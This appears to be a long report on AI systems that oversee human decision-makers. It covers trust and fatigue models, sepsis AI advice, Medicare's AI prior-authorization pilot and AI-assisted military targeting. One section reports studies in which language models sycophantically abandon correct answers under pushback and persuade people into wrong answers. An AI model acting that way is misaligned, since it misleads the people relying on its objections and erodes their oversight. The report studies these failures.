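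Measuring a success rate near 60 per cent to within ten percentage points takes about 90 cases. A designer who cannot wait that long can also use colleagues' records. Suppose a person has been right in three of five night decisions, and colleagues are right in 85 per cent of theirs. If the system gives the colleagues' rate the weight of ten cases, the person's estimate becomes (8.5 + 3) / (10 + 5), or 77 per cent. This estimate is steadier, but it judges the person partly by other people's mistakes. Using the records of colleagues with the same training and shifts is defensible, but using those of people of the same age, sex or nationality would give two people with identical records different scores.

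The count also needs an independent judgement of which decisions were right. If the system marks a decision as wrong whenever it disagrees, it will trust a clinician less for correctly rejecting its advice. It will then overrule that clinician more often, including when the clinician is right.

### Comparing the person with the task

A simple success rate ignores how hard each task was. Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration*, compare what a person can do with what the task demands. The model is "bi-directional" because it can represent either a person's trust in a robot or a robot's trust in a person. It scores each capability from 0 to 1 and gives each task a minimum requirement on the same scale. Trust is the probability of success, averaged over everything the truster believes possible about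 the other party's capabilities:

trust = ∫ P(success | λ) × bel(λ) dλ

Here λ is the set of capabilities and bel(λ) is how plausible the truster considers each set. For given capabilities, the probability of success is a product with one term for each capability i:

P(success | λ) = ∏ᵢ [1 / (1 + exp(βᵢ(rᵢ − λᵢ)))]^ζᵢ

The requirement is rᵢ, and the positive numbers βᵢ and ζᵢ set how success falls off as the task gets harder. (This β is unrelated to the one in the Beta distribution.) For a machine, the researchers make βᵢ extremely large, so that a person succeeds if every capability meets its requirement and otherwise fails. The machine believes that each capability lies somewhere between a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u, with every value in between equally likely. Its trust for one capability is then

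- 1 if r ≤ ℓ
- (u − r) / (u − ℓ) if ℓ < r < u
- 0 if r ≥ u

Before the machine has any evidence about a person, the lower and upper limits on their capability are 0 and 1. If the person succeeds at a task that requires 0.6, the lower limit rises to 0.6. If they then fail at one that requires 0.8, the upper limit falls to 0.8. For a task that requires 0.7, trust is (0.8 − 0.7) / (0.8 − 0.6), or 50 per cent. If the task also needs a second capability for which trust is 80 per cent, overall trust is the product of the two values, or 40 per cent.

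The model partly solves the problem of people performing for the monitor. Someone can improve a simple success rate by taking easy cases, but in this model, success at a task below the lower limit doesn't change their score. They can still protect their score by avoiding hard tasks they might fail.

These updating rules are too crude for a system that can overrule people. After a person succeeds once at a task that requires 0.6, the system trusts them completely with every task that requires 0.6 or less, although they may have been lucky. If they later fail at a task that requires 0.5, the lower limit falls to 0.5, but the system still trusts them completely with an identical task.

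A failure also lowers trust in capabilities that may have had nothing to do with it. Suppose a task requires a skill level of 0.3 and an alertness level of 0.7, and a person with no record fails because they are tired. The upper limit for their skill falls to 0.3, so the machine has no trust in them for any task that requires more skill.

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues offer a second method for machines with longer records. It calculates the success rate for each kind of task, then chooses the limits that make the model's predictions fit those rates as closely as possible. This uses more of the evidence, but needs enough cases of each kind of task.

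The researchers tested the model of human trust on 284 online workers in the United States. Participants rated how much sensing and processing ability an automated car needed for each of four driving tasks. They then watched videos of the car succeeding or failing at three of the tasks and rated their trust in it for the fourth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions were off by 0.196 on average, compared with 0.220 and 0.280 for two earlier models.

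The researchers tested the machine's trust in a person only in simulation. The simulated person had two fixed capabilities, and the estimates improved as the machine observed more tasks. Real people learn, tire and forget, so old evidence about them can mislead.

### Adding intent

A capable person may still not want the right outcome. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, define trust as a belief about another party's trustworthiness. For an artificial agent a and a human h,

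T(a, h) = B_a(TW_h(a))

TW_h(a) is the human's trustworthiness towards that agent, and B_a is what the agent believes about it. Trust is appropriate when the belief matches the reality:

B_a(TW_h(a)) = TW_h(a)

The agent's belief has three parts, which it combines using weights w₁, w₂ and w₃:

B_a(TW_h(a)) = w₁ B_a(ability) + w₂ B_a(benevolence) + w₃ B_a(integrity)

Ability is skill at the task in a given environment, benevolence is goodwill towards the agent, and integrity is how closely the human's priorities match the agent's. The formalization also covers the human's trust in the agent, which the agent estimates as B_a(B_h(TW_a(h))). For trust to be appropriate on both sides, that estimate must match the human's actual trust, which must match the agent's trustworthiness.

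In the paper's example, a person drives a car according to an agent's instructions, and the agent takes over when it recognises danger. The agent might judge the driver's ability from braking and distance to other cars, and willingness from how often the driver sees an instruction and ignores it. It also needs to judge whether the driver trusts it, because a driver who doesn't may ignore a correct instruction.

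Adding the scores for ability, integrity and benevolence is risky because high ability can make up for bad intent. With equal weights, someone who scores 0.9 for both ability and integrity but 0 for benevolence gets 0.6 overall. A skilled pilot who wanted to crash, as in the Germanwings case, could therefore look fairly trustworthy. Multiplying the scores, as Azevedo-Sa and colleagues do with capabilities, would give 0 instead of 0.6.

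The two research groups also disagree about what a person's trust in the machine implies. Centeio Jorge and colleagues treat it as a sign of benevolence, which should increase the machine's trust in the person. Alhaji and colleagues argue that high trust often goes with over-reliance, in which case the machine should trust the person less. The second view is safer for oversight, because a clinician who accepts every warning may be checking none of them, and a system that rewards agreement would give that clinician its highest score.

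Centeio Jorge and colleagues had not tested their formalization, and few researchers have tested such models on real work. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers from 2013 to 2023. Forty covered robots' trust in people, only ten modelled trust in both directions, and 55 tested their models only in simulation. Researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate the models. About a quarter of the papers used the model's own trust score as a measure of its quality, although such a score can rise and fall convincingly without predicting whether anyone makes a mistake.

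### Reputation and the right to correct it

In the 2021 formalization, an agent that knows nothing about a person's values averages what other agents report about that person's integrity. Such reports can be informative. In the drone experiment by Guo and colleagues, 30 people worked in pairs and told each other how much they trusted each drone. Including these reports reduced the model's typical error in predicting trust from 0.085 to 0.057 for one drone and from 0.107 to 0.082 for the other.

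But reputation can also spread a mistake. If one hospital's system wrongly records an error by a doctor and three others copy it, the doctor's average rating will include four bad reports based on one event, and the doctor may not know that any of them exist.

EU data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, but it is hard to prove that an estimate of 57 per cent is inaccurate. A right to see and correct the cases behind the estimate would be more useful. If the person in the earlier example showed that one of the two night errors was a sound decision, the night estimate would rise from 57 to 71 per cent and the overall estimate from 86 to 91. The system also needs to record where each report came from, so that a correction reaches every copy. The right to correct cases is separate from an appeal against a particular block or takeover, because a bad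 record can affect many later decisions.

### Monitoring fatigue, attention and incapacity

A good record does not help if the person has fallen asleep. Many trains have a vigilance device that requires the driver to press a pedal or button at intervals and applies the brakes if the driver does not. The device is simple and needs no camera, but it shows only that the driver responded, which a drowsy driver may do out of habit.

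Since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU has had to include a system that warns of drowsiness or inattention. Some systems detect changes in steering, while others use a camera. A common camera measure is PERCLOS, the share of time in which the eyelids cover at least 80 per cent of the pupil. Cameras can also track gaze and head position, but someone can look straight at an alarm without taking it in.

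Electrodes can record brain activity, heart rhythm and eye movements. Centeio Jorge and colleagues, in their 2024 chapter, consider such signals unrealistic for measuring trust in working teams. A surgeon or controller would also have trouble wearing electrodes all day to measure fatigue. Airlines use mathematical models that predict fatigue from rosters and sleep times, which can prevent a dangerous shift without watching anyone.

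Fatigue cannot be measured directly, so no single accuracy figure applies to all these monitors. Developers compare a monitor's output with people's own ratings of sleepiness, slow reactions in a test or observers' judgements of video. A monitor that matches one of these standards may match another poorly, and results from a simulator may not hold in a dark cab.

Incapacity is easier to define but so rare that most alarms will be false, even with an excellent detector. Suppose it happens once in 100,000 hours, and a detector catches 99 per cent of cases but gives one false alarm every 10,000 hours. In 100,000 hours, the detector will produce about one true alarm and ten false ones. The system can then ask the person to respond before it takes over. If a capable person misses one request in 1,000, and the cause of the false alarm doesn't affect that rate, there will be about one wrongful takeover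 every 10 million hours. Garmin's Autoland can start automatically and land some light aircraft when the pilot stops responding.

When there is no time for the person to answer, a system can act without diagnosing them, as Auto GCAS does by monitoring only the flight path. Designers should prefer this approach wherever the danger can be detected in the aircraft, the track or the power network early enough to act.

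A monitor can also work much worse for some people than for others. Cameras may mistake naturally narrow or drooping eyelids for sleepiness, and glasses can hide the eyes. Suppose a monitor gives false alarms in 3 per cent of shifts for nine-tenths of the staff and in 13 per cent for the rest. The average is 4 per cent, but one worker in ten gets false alarms more than four times as often as their colleagues. If those alarms feed into artificial trust, the system will interrupt these workers more often for reasons unrelated to their performance.

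Workers may reasonably object to a camera that watches their faces all day. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, but it treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. The ban therefore doesn't cover fatigue monitoring, and employers could be tempted to use the results to discipline workers. That would be unfair when the employer wrote the roster that caused the fatigue. It would also make the monitoring less effective, because people who fear punishment will hide their symptoms or learn to look alert.

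Alhaji and colleagues stress that they aim to allow for human error, not to judge people's performance. An employer could keep to that aim by processing the images on the device, deleting them at once and showing alerts only to the worker and whoever can relieve them. Investigators may want the images after an accident, but keeping everyone's footage for that purpose would make it harder to persuade people that the monitor is there to protect them.

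### Deciding who decides

A system could use its estimate of a person to choose whether the person or the AI makes each decision. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses this approach and the alternative of combining their answers. It assumes that the person's and the AI's probabilities are each calibrated within some grouping of cases, where finer groups represent more detailed knowledge.

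The researchers prove that combining the answers can preserve the AI's calibration but generally loses the person's. One reason is that the person gives only an answer, without a probability. A doctor who is 95 per cent sure of pneumonia and one who is 55 per cent sure may both write "pneumonia".

The researchers also tested a method of combining a person's answer with the AI's, using 28,997 image classifications by 145 people. The best-calibrated version of the AI never gave the best combined prediction, because the method counts evidence twice when the person and the AI see the same picture. In a second test, on skin lesions, simulated people saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, while the AI saw the image. Here the best-calibrated version gave the best combined prediction.

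Delegation avoids mixing the answers by giving each case to either the person or the AI. The best rule is to let the person decide if

P(person is right | x) > P(AI is right | x)

where x is everything the system can observe. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that whatever applies this rule must be able to separate the cases where the person is better from those where the AI is better. The more detailed the person's expertise, the more it has to know about that expertise, and if it knew enough, the person might no longer be needed.

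When the person also uses information that the system cannot observe, the system generally cannot find the best way to divide cases between the person and an AI. Suppose an AI is right in 80 per cent of a group of cases that look identical in the record. A clinician is right in 95 per cent of the half where they have learned something important from the family, and in 55 per cent of the rest. The clinician's average is 75 per cent, so the system gives every case to the AI and is right 80 per cent of the time. If it knew which families had provided information, it could divide the cases and be right 87.5 per cent of the time. More data of the same kind would not help, because the record does not show which families did so.

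The loss disappears if the hidden information never changes which of the two is better. That may be nearly true for a relay that compares two voltages, but it often isn't for a clinician at the bedside or an officer in contact with people on the ground. A system working with such people should not take a decision away from them merely because they do worse on average. It should first ask whether they know something missing from the record, and let them add it or keep the decision.

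In the example, a clinician who claimed special knowledge in exactly the right half of cases would recover all 7.5 points. One who claimed it every time would lower the result to 75 per cent, so the organisation should check how often such claims lead to better decisions.

Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, note that decisions based on artificial trust, and the way a machine communicates them, can affect the person's trust and co-operation in return. The system should explain its choice with something the person can check, such as "The record has no recent kidney test", rather than a score such as "Your reliability is 57 per cent", which invites an argument about the person.

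### Requirements

1. Before an estimate of a person can change the system's threshold or authority, the organisation must freeze all estimates and test them on later decisions. Experts who cannot see the estimates or the system's verdicts should judge at least 400 decisions in each band, such as 80 to 90 per cent. The share of right decisions must be within five percentage points of the band's average estimate, both overall and for each shift and group of staff that the organisation has chosen to compare. Testers should also plant 59 false entries in test records. The people concerned must be able to find and correct every one, and each correction must reach the estimate and all copies before the next shift.
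2. A monitor of a person's state must not trigger a takeover until the person has had a chance to respond, unless waiting would pass the last time to decide. For each group that the monitor might misjudge, including people with glasses or drooping eyelids, testers should trigger a false detection in at least 299 independent simulator sessions with alert users. A single takeover fails the test. Passing puts the rate of wrongful takeovers after a false detection below about 1 per cent at the 95 per cent level.

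## What happens when the system and the person disagree

An overseeing system will sometimes object to a decision that the person still believes is right, however well the system estimates that person's reliability. Designers should choose in advance how such a disagreement will end, because there may be only seconds to resolve it.

### Five ways to settle a disagreement

| Rule | When it works | When it fails |
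|---|---|---|
| The person decides | The person often knows something that the record lacks, or can undo a mistake | The person is incapacitated or wants the harm |
| The system decides | Little time remains, and tests have found the system usually right in disagreements | Its inputs are wrong, or the disagreement is about aims |
| The safer action wins | Everyone agrees which action is safer, and taking it needlessly does little harm | Every option is risky, as when a patient may need a dangerous drug |
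| A third party decides | There are minutes or hours to spare, and an independent expert is available | The expert sees only the system's version, or gains from one outcome |
| Someone gets more evidence | A test could change the decision, and waiting is safe | The harm grows faster than the evidence arrives |

When only seconds are left, usually only the first three rules are practical. Airline pilots, for example, must follow their collision-avoidance system even when a controller tells them otherwise.

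Taking the safer action whenever the person and the system disagree reduces missed dangers but increases needless interventions. Suppose a train stops if either the driver or the system detects a danger. If their errors are independent, they miss far fewer dangers together than either would alone. But if each raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of safe journeys, the train stops needlessly on about 10 per cent of them (1 − 0.95²).

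Getting more evidence is worthwhile if it improves the decision by more than the delay costs. Let m be the chance that the better of the two current choices is right, q the chance of choosing correctly after a test, L the loss from a wrong choice and D the cost of waiting. The test is worth doing if

(q − m) × L > D

In the earlier example, the system was right in 72 per cent of disagreements. If a test raised the chance of choosing correctly to 95 per cent, and a wrong choice did 100 units of harm, waiting for the result would be worthwhile as long as the delay did less than 23 units of harm. A reversible step can reduce the harm from waiting. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient needs fluid can give a small amount and watch the response, which both starts treatment and provides evidence.

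### The sepsis study

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treating it decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested an AI system that recommends a combination of the two. The system finds the 100 most similar past cases, groups them by treatment and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate.

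The researchers first compared the AI's recommendations with doctors' actual decisions for 6,928 patients whose records were not used to train it. They used a score that combined survival with changes in how ill the patients were. Overall, the AI's policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (95 per cent interval 1.22 to 4.61).

That advantage disappeared in some complex cases. When the plausible treatments differed widely, the AI scored 1.43 points below the doctors, and when patients had abnormal results in many organ systems, it scored 2.98 points below. Neither gap was statistically significant, but in both groups the AI did significantly worse relative to doctors than in other cases. How sick the patients were does not seem to explain the decline, because the AI's estimated lead over doctors among the most severely ill patients was 2.37 points, close to the overall figure.

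In the second part of the study, 228 US critical care physicians chose treatments for four to six complex cases each. The researchers randomly assigned each physician one type of advice and withheld it for one case. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI's advice. A choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
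|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid (p = 0.002). The study did not establish that one recommendation was better than no advice (p = 0.077) or than options to consider (p = 0.14), and no other difference between the groups was significant.

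The physicians given one recommendation still did far better than they would have by following it. The researchers had expected the less prescriptive advice to protect physicians from the AI's mistakes by leaving them more room to reason. They now think simple advice may protect physicians better because it takes less effort to understand.

### Advice adaptation

Sivaraman and colleagues explain the result by "advice adaptation", in which a physician reconsiders the case and moves towards the AI's plan without accepting all of it. For example, if the AI recommends some fluid and no vasopressor, the physician might give the recommended fluid but add a vasopressor.

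The researchers arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other, and measured how often physicians chose a plan next to the recommended one. When the recommendation was poor, the share of such decisions rose from 25.5 per cent without advice to 38.8 per cent with it. When the recommendation was good, the share fell from 48.7 to 21.3 per cent. The rise alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two changes was. When the recommendation was poor, the neighbouring plans were also much more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

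Some physicians relied on the AI too much. They chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8 per cent of decisions, compared with 8.0 per cent without advice, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations.

A log that recorded only whether physicians accepted the advice would count the other 73.2 per cent of decisions as rejections. It would not distinguish a physician who improved a poor plan from one who ignored it. Adding a category for partial acceptance would not be enough to measure the AI's influence, because physicians without advice also chose neighbouring plans about a third of the time. Researchers also need to know what people would have done without the AI.

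An overseeing system's log already holds the person's first decision. It should also record the system's objection and the person's final decision, and experts should judge whether any change was an improvement. Partial changes can be common, as they were in the 2026 trial of AI Consult.

The sepsis physicians saw the advice before they decided, so they may have responded differently from people when a system challenges a decision they have already made. But one physician wrote that the AI prompted more thought because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". The study also used experts' ratings instead of patients' survival, and most participants were academic physicians.

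### What an objection should contain

An objection should give its reason, the data behind it, how uncertain it is and what evidence would reverse it. Suppose a doctor orders a second litre of fluid for a patient with sepsis and heart failure, and the system objects. Its message might contain the following:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Start a vasopressor instead of giving a second litre |
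| Reason | After the first litre, blood pressure did not rise and oxygen levels fell |
| Data used | Blood pressure at 09:40, oxygen at 09:45 and last night's chest X-ray; no heart ultrasound |
| Uncertainty | Among similar patients, 3 of 12 died after more fluid and 6 of 30 died after a vasopressor |
| What would reverse it | An ultrasound suggesting that the heart would pump more blood if given fluid |

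The list of data lets the doctor notice an old measurement or add a missing one. The last row helps settle the disagreement by showing the doctor which test to order.

The raw numbers matter because percentages based on so few patients could mislead. The death rate was 20 per cent with the vasopressor, with a 95 per cent range of about 8 to 39 per cent, and 25 per cent with the other treatment, with a range of about 5 to 57 per cent. The patients who received each treatment may also have differed in other ways. Evidence this weak could justify asking the doctor to reconsider, but not blocking the order.

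A busy doctor may not read five rows. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct information first and letting the user open the rest. A pilot with two seconds left has no time for either, so pilots have to learn the system's reasons in training and review its actions after the flight.

### Do explanations and uncertainty displays help?

Giving people more information does not reliably improve their calibration. In the skin-lesion experiment, Ventura and colleagues also introduced the AI with examples of confident predictions, uncertain ones or one of each, but unlike the warning about a weakness, none of these reliably improved calibration.

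The scores could be hard to interpret. One prediction had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100, but its reliability score was 11 because the image was unlike those in the training data. A lay person had to work out that the AI could be confident and still unreliable. The experiment did not test whether the score or explanation was better than nothing, because everyone received both.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged the answers' accuracy better when the wording reflected each model's own confidence.

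Offering several options can also convey uncertainty, but it did not help the sepsis physicians much. Those shown options chose one of them in 38.5 per cent of decisions, compared with 15.6 per cent without advice, and showed no sign of being more selective when the advice was poor. One physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

Ventura and colleagues also cite research in which people relied on AI less blindly when they had to commit to their own answer before seeing its advice. An overseeing system has this advantage by design, as long as people do not start entering careless first answers and waiting for the system to correct them.

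### Models that give in and models that persuade

A language model may withdraw a correct objection just to agree with a person who argues with it, a tendency called sycophancy. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged answers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on mathematics and medicine. The models changed their answers in 58.2 per cent of cases, moving to a correct answer in 43.5 per cent of all cases and to a wrong one in 14.7 per cent, so about one change in four made the answer worse. Challenges that cited sources were the most likely to make a model abandon a correct answer.

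Changing an answer when challenged is useful only if the system withdraws wrong answers more often than correct ones. Suppose a system raises 100 objections, 70 of them correct, and the person challenges them all. If it withdraws 60 per cent of both the correct and the wrong objections, 28 correct and 12 wrong ones remain. The share that are correct is still 70 per cent, and 42 correct warnings have been lost. If it instead withdraws 10 per cent of the correct objections and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, 63 correct and 6 wrong ones remain, and 91 per cent are correct.

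An AI model can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while either an AI model or a paid person tried to influence their answers. When the aim was to mislead, people chose the wrong answer about 46 per cent of the time with the AI and about 35 per cent with the human persuaders.

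Professional training does not fully protect people from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial published in 2026, tested 44 physicians who had taken a course on using AI. Those given sound advice from ChatGPT scored about 85 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73 per cent.

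Newer models have since replaced the ones used in these experiments, so an organisation needs to test the model it plans to use. It should also limit how long the system and the person argue, because otherwise the more persistent side may win even when it is wrong. If neither side has new facts after one exchange, the system should stop trying to persuade the person and apply the rule the designers chose for settling disagreements.

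### Medicare's AI-assisted reviews

A US government pilot called WISeR uses AI to help review doctors' treatment plans. It began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and covers more than a dozen kinds of procedure, including steroid injections for back pain. Private companies carry out the reviews for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, which has traditionally required advance approval for few treatments. CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the official notice from the agency that runs Medicare, describes the pilot as a six-year effort to reduce fraud, waste and abuse.

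CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a human clinician must review every refusal. The agency argues that the pilot, which excludes emergency care, protects patients from unnecessary procedures that can cause pain, bleeding or infection. Doctors can treat a patient without asking for approval, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

Medicare's regional contractors still formally approve or deny each claim, but they must follow the company's decision. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, therefore concluded in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026) that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance and that the pilot did not change Medicare's coverage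 rules, but the GAO found that the government should have submitted the notice to Congress before the pilot took effect.

Strictly speaking, WISeR can block payment but not treatment. For a patient who cannot afford the procedure, the result may be the same.

### How doctors can challenge a refusal

According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a refusal letter must explain the decision in detail and tell the doctor how to contest it. There are three routes:

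1. The doctor can resubmit the request with more evidence, as many times as they like.
2. When resubmitting, the doctor can ask to discuss the case with a company clinician who has relevant expertise.
3. The doctor can provide the treatment anyway, submit a claim, wait for Medicare to deny it and then use the normal appeals process.

The company should usually answer each request within three days, or within two if a delay could endanger the patient. The third route brings in someone outside the company, but only after the patient or the provider has risked having to pay for the treatment.

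The companies have a financial interest in the outcome because they earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a request. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out safeguards. A company loses its payment if a resubmission or appeal overturns the refusal, and it can earn only one payment per patient for a given service. CMS also audits decisions and can reduce payments for inaccurate or late ones. The American Medical Association still warned that paying companies this way could lead them to refuse necessary care, as GAO noted in its decision.

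The safeguards work less well when few doctors contest refusals. Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal, and doctors overturn 30 per cent of the wrongful ones. The company would still earn an average of $70 per wrongful refusal, before penalties and the cost of further reviews. Audits therefore have to include refusals that nobody contested.

### The pilot's first year

The agency soon found problems with the companies and sent letters to four of the six between January and March, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters. The agency questioned the pattern of refusals in Washington and told the reviewer there that some of its letters were incomplete or blank, which would leave a doctor unable to tell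 what evidence to add.

The New Jersey company accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona company blamed technical problems and a rushed start, and said its clinical reviews were unaffected. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that patients lost necessary care.

Critics consider the harm more serious. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued the agency to obtain its records. Cohen (2026), in the group's article *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, writes that the records show widespread delays and reports of harm to patients. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, call for stronger legal limits on government use of automated decisions. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors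 and Delays*, reports similar complaints from doctors and patients, but also notes that officials argue advance approval can reduce fraud and control costs.

Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old patient in Seattle, was denied a steroid injection for back pain three times. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, reports that Magnuson was outraged to learn that AI had made the decision. Under the pilot's rules, a clinician should have reviewed each refusal. If one did, Magnuson did not know, and a review that patients don't know about will do little for their trust.

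Approval can take weeks even when each reply has a deadline. Hanson also reports a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, where procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. Critics in a paper posted by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) complain that companies often meet the deadline by refusing the first request, which forces the doctor to submit it again.

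The pilot has reduced the use of the procedures it covers. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett of the first six months. Compared with other states, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 per cent and other targeted services by about 20 per cent, while other care did not change significantly. But the study could not determine whether patients had needed the care they went without (University of Minnesota, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*).

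The main measure in the hospital trial of the near-block on warfarin had the same weakness. Medicare could learn more by having independent clinicians judge a random sample of refusals and following the patients' outcomes. Even that would miss patients whose doctors never asked for approval because they expected a refusal.

### Requirements

1. If people can argue with the system, testers must challenge at least 59 correct objections with each kind of pressure it is likely to face, including repetition, claims of seniority and invented citations. They must give it no new facts, and it must maintain every objection. Testers must also correct the data behind at least 59 mistaken objections, and the system must withdraw every one. Passing puts the failure rate in each test below about 5 per cent at the 95 per cent level.
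2. If the system can refuse an order or payment for it, testers must submit at least 59 sound requests that it wrongly refuses. Every refusal must give its reason, the data used, the uncertainty and the evidence that would reverse it. A qualified reviewer whose pay does not depend on the outcome must overturn every refusal before the last time to decide. The time allowed must run from the first request to the final decision, and a resubmission must not restart it. Passing puts the rate of uncorrected refusals below about 5 per cent at the same level.

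## Keeping human review real in military targeting

A person can disagree with a system only if they have time to form their own view. In military targeting, the work of choosing and checking what to attack, they may have very little time. Armed forces that use AI for this work usually stress that a human makes the final decision, but software with no formal authority can still shape that decision so strongly that human approval adds little.

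### How a recommendation comes to govern a decision

The Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. The Pentagon made it an official long-term programme in March 2026, as Brian Hudson notes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

Maven has only an advisory role, but it influences what people look at. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 US raid in Syria in which Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two farm workers on their way home and maimed a third. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm. A person decided to attack, but the decision arose only because the software had detected the vehicle.

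If a system lists 500 possible targets in order and a team has time to examine 100, the order determines which 100 get any human judgement. The list may also leave out reasons to spare a building, because the software was designed to find reasons to strike it.

The pace at which targets arrive limits how carefully people can review them. Suppose a team has 1,000 working hours a day, and each target takes 50 minutes to prepare and 10 to review. The team can handle 1,000 targets a day. If AI cuts preparation to 5 minutes, the team can either spend 55 minutes reviewing each of those targets or keep the 10-minute review and handle 4,000.

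Commanders choose how to use the time that AI tools save, and US officials differ on what that time is for. In the Manila Bulletin article *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), a Pentagon official describes tools that help troops identify targets and strike them faster, whereas officials at US Special Operations Command talk about giving troops more time.

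The Israeli magazine +972 reported that soldiers early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system designed to identify members of Hamas. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) notes evidence that Lavender was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, someone who approved every name on a list of 100 would approve about ten wrong ones. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants, and says its information systems are only tools for analysts.

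### How many reviewers do 1,000 targets need?

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is one every 86 seconds. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the number of reviewers who must be on duty at any moment is

reviewers = targets per day × person-minutes per target / 1,440

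The table applies this to the first day and to the average for the first month, when the total reached 13,000. The review times are illustrative and do not come from the war.

| Review of each target | Reviewers on duty for 1,000 targets a day | Reviewers on duty for 433 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| One person for 10 minutes | 7 | 3 |
| Two people for 30 minutes | 42 | 18 |
| Two people for 2 hours | 167 | 72 |

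Keeping 42 people on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes 126 people, before allowing for breaks. Targets also arrive unevenly. If half of the 1,000 came in the first six hours, the half-hour review would need about 83 people on duty during those hours.

These are modest numbers for a large armed force, so a high rate of strikes doesn't by itself make careful review impossible. But someone has to provide enough reviewers or slow the strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that the time operators get to review the intelligence is "exceedingly small", and that mistakes will follow.

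The rate of strikes does not show how long anyone spent on a particular target, because planners may have checked many of the first day's targets months or years earlier, without hurry. But early reviews go out of date. If 1 per cent of sites change use each year, about 49 of 1,000 targets will have changed within five years of their last check.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

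The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so most of the public explanation comes from unnamed officials.

The US almost certainly carried out the strike. Officials have confirmed US involvement to several news organisations. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility.

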